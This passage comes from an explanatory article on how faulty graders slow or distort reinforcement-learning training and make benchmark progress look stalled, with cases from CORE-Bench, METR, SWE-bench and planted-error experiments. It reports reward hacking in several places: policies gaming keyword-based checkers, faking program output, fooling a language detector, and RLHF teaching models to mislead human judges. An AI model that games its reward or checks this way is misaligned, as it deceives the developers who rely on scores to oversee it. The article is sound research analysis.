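$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The first term is the chance that all of them pass, and the second is the chance that all of them fail. Here *p* is the reported success rate, so false rejections push it towards zero and make all-zero groups more common.

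If the policy succeeds on 30% of attempts, a perfect grader gives all zeros to about 6% of groups of eight attempts (0.7⁸). A grader that rejects 90% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones lowers the reported success rate to 3%, so about 78% of groups get all zeros (0.97⁸).

| False rejection rate | All-zero groups when the true success rate is 30% | All-zero groups when it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
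| 0% | 6% | 66% |
| 20% | 11% | 72% |
| 50% | 27% | 82% |
| 90% | 78% | 96% |

Difficult prompts lose a larger share of their useful groups, because few of their groups contain a success in the first place. A false rejection rate of 50% removes about a quarter of the useful groups when the true success rate is 30%, but nearly half when it is 5%.

The groups that still have some variance are also less useful for training. When the grader rejects 90% of correct answers, most of these groups contain only one accepted rollout, and on average about two of the seven rejected rollouts are also correct. The update makes those correct answers less likely.

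Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, measure the remaining signal by how much the advantage of a good rollout exceeds that of a bad one. On average, this gap is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reported rewards. Learning continues as long as J is positive, stops when it is zero and reverses when it is negative. They estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps, although the exact slowdown varies because it also depends on σ.

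The formula assumes very large groups. For the policy with 30% success and 90% false rejection, it gives a signal about a quarter as strong as with a perfect grader. With groups of eight, the same calculation gives about an eighth, because in so many groups every answer scores zero. The policy would still learn, but it could look stuck within an ordinary training budget. More training steps may not fully make up for the weaker signal. *Noise-corrected GRPO* shows that when training also penalizes the policy for drifting from its reference copy, a weakened reward makes the policy settle at a lower level.

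The ten-criterion rubric can stall training as well as make an improving model look stuck. For the model that meets each criterion 80% of the time, all eight responses in a group would score zero in 40% of groups even with a perfect judge, and in 84% with the faulty one.

### Errors that cluster, and zeros that are correct

Grading errors do more harm when they fall on the same prompts. Suppose a checker rejects every answer to half the prompts, perhaps because their reference answers have an awkward format, and so rejects half of all correct answers. At a true success rate of 30%, about 53% of groups would be all zeros, compared with 27% if the same number of errors fell at random.

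In nearly 25,000 groups of eight answers from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors within a group. All eight answers got the same grade in 65% to 67% of the groups, while the average pass rate alone would predict 9% to 10%. A perfect grader would also produce such groups, because prompts differ in difficulty and the policy solves some every time and others never. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much harm the checker does. Difficulty may also explain part of the correlation between errors.

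Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, come closer to isolating how many apparent failures are due to the checker. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 hard mathematics problems, sampling eight rollouts per problem, then had two language models regrade the rollouts that the rule-based checker had rejected. Early in training, the checker found no correct rollout for about 50% of problems, but regrading reduced that figure to 35%. So for about 15% of problems, the model had produced a correct answer and received no credit for it.

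A stall can also occur without any known fault in the grader. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with pass-or-fail rewards. With groups of four answers, average accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 28.4% after 200 steps, and 69% of the groups they logged in one run had zero variance in their rewards. Accuracy reached 81.7% with groups of eight. It reached 73.8% with groups of four when they used a fixed reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, without subtracting the group average. The model's starting score was low for school problems, so some of the failures may have been due to the format or length of the answers, but the experiment shows how much the training method contributes to a stall.

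Larger groups also help with a faulty grader. At 90% false rejection and 30% true success, increasing the group size from 8 to 64 would reduce the share of all-zero groups from 78% to 14%, but it requires eight times as many rollouts per prompt. Better prompt selection is more limited because, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out, no selection method can create a learning signal on a prompt with a success rate of zero. If a training program drops such prompts to save compute, it will also drop those that the policy solves but the grader always rejects, which makes the fault harder to notice.

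### Coarse scales and bunched scores

Graders that give partial credit can also produce ties. If four answers deserve 3.6, 3.8, 4.1 and 4.4 on a five-point scale, a judge limited to whole numbers scores them all 4, and GRPO gets no training signal from the differences. The same happens when a judge gives nearly every competent answer a 7 out of 10.

For pass-or-fail rewards, the coarsest scale, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the size of the update from a group of rollouts has an upper limit proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This limit is highest when half the rollouts pass and falls to zero as the group approaches all passing or all failing.

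A reward model can rank every output correctly and still train a policy slowly if its scores are too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model scores the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls to a thousandth, the minimum time becomes ten times as long. Accuracy does not appear in the bound because it depends only on the order of the outputs, not on the distance between their scores.

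To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models put on the same overall scale. A high-quality reward model stood in for true human preferences. They made a version of it that kept every ranking but gave different outputs closer scores. This version had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. The ordinary reward models correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own outputs, but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Training with the perfectly accurate version raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones.

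Accuracy still matters, especially in longer training. In the same experiments, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate reward models and could then fall, as the policy learned to exploit their errors. Variance and accuracy together predicted the gain in true reward after one pass through the training data better than either did alone. The best reward model also depended on the policy, because a grader that gives clearly different scores to one model's typical outputs may give almost the same score to all of another's. A grader can therefore work well at the start of training but stop distinguishing between the policy's outputs as the policy changes.

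These experiments used a training algorithm that, unlike GRPO, does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of each group's scores. In GRPO, that division magnifies small differences between scores. Four rollouts that score 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 get the same advantages as four that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. But the division magnifies the judge's random errors too. If those errors are also about 0.01, the advantages will reflect chance as much as quality.

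### Criteria that every rollout fails

Adding up many criteria avoids most exact ties, but some criteria may still contribute nothing to learning. If every rollout in a group meets a criterion, or none does, the criterion adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average. The same happens when a judge always rejects a criterion, so the policy gets no credit for learning to meet it.

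Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, measured how common such criteria are for models that had not yet trained on the rubrics. They sampled groups of answers to 1,300 prompts, some from HealthBench and some from a set of questions about images. Depending on the model and the data, 20% to 33% of the criteria were met by none of the answers in a group, and another 17% to 26% were met by all of them. Together, these criteria carried 45% to 51% of the reward weight. The weights people had given the criteria were almost unrelated to how much the verdicts differed between answers.

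Their method, POW3R, shifts weight towards criteria on which the rollouts currently differ. It multiplies each human weight by a factor that starts at 1. After each pass through the training data, it does the following:

1. It calculates the standard deviation of the verdicts on each criterion across the group's 16 rollouts, and divides it by the average for criteria of the same category, such as accuracy or style.
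2. It averages the result with 1 and limits it to between 0.67 and 1.5, so that no criterion loses its weight entirely.
3. It moves the factor a fifth of the way towards this new value, then rescales the weights so that each category keeps its share of the reward.

For example, a category might contain two criteria that humans weighted equally, one that half the rollouts meet and one that all of them meet. If those rates held, the first criterion would end up with about 2.2 times the weight of the second. If the policy later began to fail the second criterion some of the time, that criterion's weight would recover.

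Training with POW3R raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 28.0% to 32.7%. Fixed weights raised it to 29.6%, or to 30.5% when they treated all categories equally. In one setting that the researchers examined in detail, POW3R reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. All six models trained with an all-or-nothing reward finished within 0.2 points of where they had started, probably because too few of their early answers met every criterion.

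POW3R's gains are more certain than the explanation for them. They more likely come from the changed balance among the criteria on which rollouts differ than from the wider spread of rewards within a group, which Tyagi and colleagues emphasize. The method widens that spread by 25% to 37%, but GRPO divides by the spread, so widening it cannot by itself strengthen the signal.

POW3R also uses the judge's verdicts to decide what the policy can learn. If the judge wrongly rejects a criterion every time, the criterion looks out of reach, and POW3R lowers its weight. If the judge decides a criterion almost at random, the rollouts appear to differ, and POW3R gives more weight to noise. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead raises the weight of the kinds of criteria that the policy keeps failing, which could favor a criterion that the judge wrongly rejects. It measures those failures in a separate grading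 pass, so the risk depends on whether that pass makes the same mistake. Raising a weight also cannot help with a criterion that every rollout fails, because its contribution to the update is still zero, as *CompoWorld* (2026) notes in an analysis of a similar method.

### When a harsh grader still teaches

A grader can be very strict without slowing training. A constant deduction cancels when answers to the same prompt are compared with each other, so it can even differ from prompt to prompt. A judge that takes 0.1 off every medical answer and 0.3 off every legal one gives the same advantages as a judge that takes off nothing. The reported score is too low, but it still rises by the full amount of any true improvement.

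Halving every score has no effect on training when advantages are computed by dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, because both halve. Scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 give the same advantages as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Halving does flatten the reported curve, though, so it can help make an improving model look stuck.

Strictness becomes harmful when it makes answers of different quality score the same. If a grader subtracts 0.5 from scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 but cannot go below zero, the results are 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The policy can no longer learn that the third answer was better than the fourth.

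A stricter standard can restore a training signal that a lenient one has lost because the policy has become good at the task. If 95% of rollouts pass, about two thirds of groups of eight contain only passes and provide no training signal. If a higher standard passes only the better half of the rollouts, fewer than 1% of groups have zero variance. This helps only if the stricter standard still tracks real quality. A grader that halves the pass rate by rejecting good answers at random produces just as much variance, but much of it is noise.

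## Which apparent plateaus turned out to be grader faults?

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The older Opus 4.1 had scored 51%. Days later, Opus 4.5's score was 95%, and the benchmark's developers declared CORE-Bench solved. Grading bugs account for only about a third of the gain, although Anthropic presents the episode mainly as a warning about them.

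### Two changes to CORE-Bench

The developers had run every model in CORE-Agent, their own scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran Opus 4.5 in the company's scaffold, Claude Code, and also found errors in the grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the developers spent three days checking his results. Their leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the automatic and manually corrected scores separately, so readers can distinguish the effect of changing the scaffold from the effect of correcting the grading.

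| Model | CORE-Agent, automatic score | Claude Code, automatic score | Claude Code, after manual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | 95% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | – |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | – |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | – |

With the grader unchanged, switching to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points, from 19 of 45 tasks to 35. Correcting the grading added another 18 points, bringing the result to 42 of 44 tasks after the developers dropped one. Opus 4.1, however, did worse in Claude Code. The developers are unsure why, but they suggest that the Claude 4.5 models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

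The main grading fault came from a rule meant to allow for variation between runs. The developers had run each task three times, and the grader accepted any number inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which another run should fall. With three runs, the standard formula gives an interval of about five standard deviations on either side of the average. But when all three runs produced the same number, the standard deviation was zero and so was the interval's width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. In Anthropic's example, an answer of 96.12 failed because the expected answer was 96.124991….

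Other tasks had unclear instructions, and the grader accepted only one of several reasonable readings. The developers checked the model's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and marked them all correct. The task they dropped was impossible because it depended on a dataset no longer online.

The developers had planned to open a second, private set of papers once an agent passed 80%. The correction raised the automatic score of 78% to well above that threshold.

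It is less clear how Opus 4.5 compares with the other models after the correction. The leaderboard shows a manually checked score for only one agent, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Sonnet 4.5 might also gain from regrading, so the gap between 95% and 62% probably overstates the difference between the two models. The developers also didn't publish a corrected score for Opus 4.5 in the old scaffold. The grading errors may have lowered its score less there, if it reached fewer correct answers.

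### Targets that models had to exceed

A grading fault can also favor some models over others without making any of them appear to plateau. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. According to Anthropic, METR discovered that the instructions for several of its tasks were to reach a stated score, but the agent had to exceed that score to pass. If the target was 90% accuracy, an agent that stopped at exactly 90% would fail, while one that ignored the target and kept optimizing would pass. The fault penalized models such as Claude for following the instructions.

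In January 2026, METR expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, of which 40 got a new definition. METR generally removed or changed tasks because the description was confusing, the task was easy to exploit, or the scoring function had errors. METR does not list the threshold tasks separately, so nobody outside METR can work out how much those tasks had lowered Claude's scores.

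The new estimates don't suggest that the effect was large. If the threshold fault had substantially lowered Claude's estimates, fixing it should have raised them more than those of other recent models. But the estimates for three Claude models rose by 7% to 18%, while those for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 rose by 29% and 55%. This is weak evidence, because METR changed many other tasks at the same time and the estimates are very uncertain. For example, the new estimate for Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

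The faulty tasks didn't hide the general trend either. For models released since 2023, METR estimated that the time horizon doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. Broken tasks matter more when a measure requires near-perfect reliability. If 2% of the tasks in a suite rejected every correct solution, no model could succeed on 99% of the suite. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason for not reporting a 99% time horizon.

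### The ceiling on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified comes closer to a true plateau. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 that seemed fair. Anthropic reports that scores rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. Then progress slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

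*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had flawed tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. The tests were too narrow in about 49 tasks and too wide in about 26, and the other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

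A test is too narrow when it requires a detail that a correct solution doesn't need. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, include type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. A correct solution that doesn't define a function with that name fails because the test file cannot load.

A test is too wide when it checks for work that isn't in the task description. Another task came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three separate problems in one function. The description mentions only the third, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the third problem and then failed the tests for the other two.

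The 59.4% figure applies only to the difficult tasks that OpenAI chose to audit. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed these and solved all the others would pass 418 of 500 tasks, or about 84%. The leading score of 80.9% was therefore only about three points below the highest score a perfect programmer could expect without guessing or inside knowledge.

However, models did have inside knowledge, because the tasks and their solutions come from public software projects, and the solutions can end up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and it guessed that hidden tests would check for the new behavior.

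OpenAI tested how common such leaks were by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Leaked knowledge is especially useful on a flawed task, because it can include the requirement missing from the description.

This makes it harder to say how much of the slowdown the benchmark caused. A score of 80.9% leaves about 95 failures. If the leading model failed all 82 flawed tasks, they made up about 86% of its failures, and it had almost nothing left to gain. If it passed 31 of them, as GPT-5.2 may have done, flawed tasks made up only about half of its failures, and it also failed about 45, or roughly a tenth, of the sound tasks. The flawed tests probably explain much of the slowdown, but the models may have had more room for real improvement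 than the 84% ceiling suggests.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### More broken tasks, but no plateau

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, but when OpenAI audited it in July 2026, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, nearly twice the share it had found in SWE-bench Verified. Scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a curve that doesn't suggest a faulty grader.

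OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains how OpenAI reached this estimate. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 to be broken.

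If broken tasks always rejected correct work, the best possible score would have been about 73% by the first count and 66% by the second. The leading model scored well above both, partly because some broken tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution can pass.

| | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Of these, tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |
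| Highest score if every broken task fails | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Highest score if tests that check too little pass | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Best reported score | 80.3% | 80.3% |

Lenient tests cannot be the whole explanation. Even if the leading model passed every sound task and every task with a lenient test, it must also have passed at least 26 to 37 tasks with other faults, such as overly strict tests or misleading descriptions. A strict test rejects many correct solutions but not all, and a model may pass one by happening to choose the expected function name or by copying the style of the surrounding code. OpenAI's agents tried not to count tasks as broken if the nearby code made the missing details clear, so such passes should be less common among the tasks they flagged.

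Memorization is another likely reason. In its earlier study, OpenAI had found fewer leaks in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete solution. But AI companies have since attached warnings to their own scores, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. A note to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 results mentions evidence of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 says its checks flagged some problems in both benchmarks. How much each cause contributed is unknown. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot recalculate the models' scores without the broken tasks.

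The starting score also mattered because models at 23.3% were still failing hundreds of sound tasks, so they could improve a great deal before the broken ones limited their scores. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had similar room to rise, and they doubled before progress slowed. Tasks whose graders reject correct work slow progress most visibly once a model has solved most of the other tasks.

A benchmark can also be faulty while scores on it are rising. OpenAI's two counts of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro imply that at least 8 to 14 points of the leading score came from those tasks. OpenAI retracted its recommendation to adopt the benchmark five months after making it. It now hopes for benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically to test models, rather than ones built from the history of software projects.

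### A reward model that never saw the story

In the benchmark cases, the models were better than their scores showed. A faulty grader in training can cause the opposite problem, reward hacking. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2025 conference paper, may describe a case of this. It reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers more accurate.

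One of its experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy stayed near 50%, the same as guessing.

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll repeated the experiment as a first step toward building on this work. They got similar results, but their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original study's starting model already chose B for 88.5% of questions. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they trace the problem to the code that prepared the models' inputs.

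The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It could reward an argument for sounding plausible, but couldn't check whether it was true. The policy received the story, but the code cut it off after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o compared the shortened stories with the full ones and judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

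The researchers then gave both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it went from about 52% to about 50%.

To find out which change was responsible, the researchers kept the new model and the reasoning but removed the missing text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text was probably the main reason the model had failed to learn. But accuracy did not fall as reward rose, as it had in the original experiment, so that decline must have depended partly on the older model or how it was prompted. The researchers also removed the text from both models at once, so they could not tell how much of the harm came from the uninformed reward model and how much from the shortened stories.

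This was a real stall in training, not just an apparent plateau. The original study measured accuracy against the correct answers throughout, so regrading the old outputs would not have revealed more progress. A more capable reward model would not have helped much either, because it could not have determined the correct answer from its input.

The original study's first author disputes that this was a mistake. He told Fluri and his colleagues that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either, and that human evaluators often have limited information in practice. Fluri's team replies that those judges had other help in deciding which answer was right, and that the original paper never mentions withholding the story. Their objection is persuasive for this experiment. Real evaluators often lack information, but a study that deliberately removes the evidence they need cannot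 show how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead.

The re-examination is also limited. Fluri and his colleagues had little computing power, reran only one of the original study's three settings, and did not repeat its tests with human judges. They found that the programming experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, but they did not retrain a model without those limits. They accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the original study measured how strong that incentive is in a normal set-up.

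### How the faults came to light

In each of these cases, people found the fault by examining answers, tasks or code, not from the score alone. Carlini and the CORE-Bench developers examined answers that the grader had rejected, and OpenAI found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified by studying the tasks that o3 kept failing. Fluri and his colleagues noticed a strange pattern in their model's answers and then read the code. Anthropic advises developers to read the records of failed attempts when scores stop climbing, and warns that a task is usually broken if a leading model fails it in every one of many attempts.

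Reviewing failed tasks becomes a more productive way to find benchmark errors as models improve. When CORE-Bench was released, the best agents scored about 20%, failing roughly 36 of the 45 tasks, mostly because they were not good enough. When Opus 4.5 reached 78%, it failed only ten tasks, eight of them because of the grading or the impossible task. The benchmark's developers could hardly have foreseen some of these errors, which arose when the agent solved a task correctly by an unexpected method.

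These cases cannot show how often a plateau is the grader's fault. Researchers have more reason to publish a surprising grader error than to report that they checked a hundred failures and the grader was right about all of them.

Reading only the failures can also bias a correction upwards, because it finds correct answers that the grader rejected but not wrong ones that it accepted. The CORE-Bench developers focused their manual checks on the tasks that remained unsolved, so any wrong answers that had passed would still count towards the 95%. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro examined whether successes were valid as well as whether failures were fair, and so found tests that let incomplete work through.

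## What happens to training when the reward is wrong?

To measure the effect of a faulty reward, researchers need tasks with known answers, so that they can track the model's true score while it trains on a different one. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a perfect answer checker. Some errors only slowed learning. Others stopped the model at a mediocre level or destroyed its ability to do the task, even though the faulty checker gave it high rewards.

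### Errors planted in a perfect checker

The task was to add and subtract three to six long decimal numbers. Two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, trained for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems with four rollouts per problem, so the training outputs gave a fair estimate of the true score. Both models started at roughly 20% and reached about 90% with the perfect checker.

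A policy can learn to trigger or avoid a grader's systematic errors, such as those that depend on an answer's format or on a particular word, but not its random ones. The rate of systematic errors therefore changes during training.

After training, each model made 16 attempts at each of 500 new problems. The table shows the share of correct attempts for some of the planted errors.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
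|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Systematic: rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Systematic: rejects correct answers not in that format | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Systematic: accepts numbers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Systematic: accepts any answer with a word typical of sound solutions | 64.3% | 54.3% |
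| Systematic: accepts any answer with a word typical of a bad method | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false rejections lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points. When the checker rejected a common format, both models stopped using it and then learned almost normally. Egashira and colleagues call these cases delayed training because the true score rises late but ends up near the usual level. That description doesn't always fit OLMo, which was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when half of its correct answers were rejected at random. More steps might have closed the gap, but a developer who could train for only 500 steps would have ended up with a worse model.

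Systematic false acceptances did much more damage. By about step 50, the checker that tolerated near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer. From then on, nearly all groups had zero reward variance, and the true score stopped rising. The plateaus may reflect even less learning than the table suggests. Qwen already solved 53.3% of the problems before training with less random sampling, so 64.3% is a modest improvement.

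The plateaus and collapses also appeared across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and with the larger OLMo3-32B. But arithmetic with planted errors is far simpler than most real training, where a grader may have several faults at once.

### Why the error rate did not predict the damage

A checker that accepts any answer containing a certain word also rewards whatever usually comes with that word. One of the two words in the table often opened a normal worked solution, so the model learned to begin with it and still reasoned mostly correctly. The other word was typical of computer code, so the model learned to write a program, which it could not run, and then made up the output.

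Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of rollouts that contain the pattern, $|S_t|$ is their number, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage that rollout $i$ would get from a perfect checker. The conditional advantage is positive if rollouts with the pattern tend to be better than other rollouts for the same problem, and negative if they tend to be worse. For example, if two of four rollouts are correct, their true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A phrase that appears in both correct rollouts and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. A phrase that appears in one correct rollout and both wrong ones has a conditional advantage of about −0.33.

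The researchers then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a different three-word phrase. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs illustrate the general pattern:

| Share of initial answers with the phrase | Conditional advantage | True score the run settled at |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
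| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus even when they were fairly rare, because the model learned them along with correct reasoning. For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the outcome depended on their initial frequency. The last two phrases in the table had similarly negative conditional advantages, but one did almost no harm and the other ruined the model. Early in training, the policy can earn rewards either by solving problems or by using the phrase. If the phrase is rare and tends to come with wrong answers, correct solutions probably become common first and displace it. If the phrase is common enough, the policy learns it first, along with the bad habits that come with it.

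This would have been hard to predict from the checker's initial error rate. With a phrase that appears in 12.8% of answers, the checker initially accepts about 13% of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones. J, the share of a true gain that reaches the reported score, is therefore about 0.87. If the errors were random, training should have gone nearly as well as with a perfect checker. Instead, the true score fell to 2%, while the same model scored 87.4% when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random.

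Reducing the number of errors can even make the outcome worse. In one experiment, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either slightly too high or slightly too low, instead of on both sides. This checker made fewer errors at first than the two-sided one, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo. With a one-sided band, the correct answer lies at the edge of the accepted range rather than in the middle, and the reward pushes the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

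The outcome depends on the model being trained as well as the checker. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, the word that had ruined the other two models had no effect because this model never used it. But tolerance for near misses, which had caused a plateau in the other models, led to collapse at most settings, probably because this model could already produce nearly correct answers and the checker gave no extra reward for exact ones.

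An error that occurs only some of the time is also harder to exploit. When the checker accepted the most harmful word in only half the cases, neither model learned to use that word, and training was close to normal. When the checker accepted it in 80% of cases, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps.

Conditional advantage explains these outcomes better than it predicts them. To calculate it, a developer needs a trusted score for each rollout and must already suspect a particular pattern. The developer could check a suspected pattern on a small sample graded by hand, but this would not reveal patterns that nobody had thought of.

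### What the reward curve shows

When a policy learns to exploit a false acceptance, the reported reward climbs quickly to nearly its maximum and stays there. Developers who see only that curve will probably conclude that the model has mastered the task, even though its true score may have levelled off at 64% or fallen to almost zero. A high, flat reward is a reason to check the outputs, particularly if the reward rose faster than expected for a task of that difficulty.

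A low, flat reward suggests that the checker is rejecting correct answers, although the policy may simply be failing. In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Almost all correct answers scored zero at first, so the models had very little to learn from. Qwen eventually began to answer in Chinese, and its score then rose. OLMo instead got past the checker by adding repetitive English words that made the language-detection software misidentify the language. Both models learned the arithmetic, but later than they did when the checker rejected only one format.

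These recoveries were possible because the policy could earn a reward by changing something about its answers. If the checker rejects every answer in a domain, such as geometry in a mathematics set, no change of style helps. Egashira and colleagues point out that training on that domain can then at best plateau. For instance, if geometry made up a fifth of the training questions, the reported reward could never exceed 80%. The model might still improve at geometry by learning from other questions, but the reported reward would not reflect that improvement.

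Two faults together can produce a training curve that neither would produce alone. When the rule against English was combined with the rule that accepted any answer containing the less harmful word, Qwen's training was only delayed, because Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped using the English word, so the second fault no longer mattered. OLMo collapsed completely under the same combination.

### When a real checker rejects correct answers

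False rejections also occur when researchers haven't introduced them deliberately. *TinyV*, by Xu and colleagues, found that 38.5% of rejected mathematics answers were correct. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 problems, four times each, and graded the answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. Two language models then reviewed the rejected answers that had the required format, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. The researchers checked 200 of these accepted answers by hand and disagreed with the models on only one.

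The most common cause of wrong rejections was natural language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as writing an interval where the reference had an inequality. The 38.5% figure is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. Calculating the latter would also require counting the correct answers it accepted.

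By the end of training, the checker had rejected at least one correct answer for about half of the problems. This share grew steadily after the first pass through the data, probably because the models were trying a wider range of answer formats.

To reduce these errors, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck answers that Prime Verifier rejected. Because TinyV checked only those answers, training took just 6% longer. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B after training with and without TinyV. HardVerify-Math is a set of 250 questions that the researchers chose because the answers are hard to check.

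| Test | Prime Verifier alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| AMC competition problems | 44.6% | 43.4% |
| Olympiad problems | 31.7% | 32.4% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% |

Most of the average gain came from the first test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, gained a similar 2.8 points on average. These gains may overstate what a second check would add in ordinary training, because the researchers selected training questions that had produced false rejections. But they may also understate how much the models improved on the other three tests, because Prime Verifier graded those tests and could reject the same kinds of correct answers again.

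The second check can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it cannot correct a false acceptance and may add new ones. Gupta and Joshi note that the study does not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. TinyV's benefit still suggests that false rejections can do more than delay training. In the arithmetic experiments, the policy could avoid most false rejections by changing its format, but that may not be possible when the reference answer itself is hard to compare.

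### When a real grader accepts wrong answers

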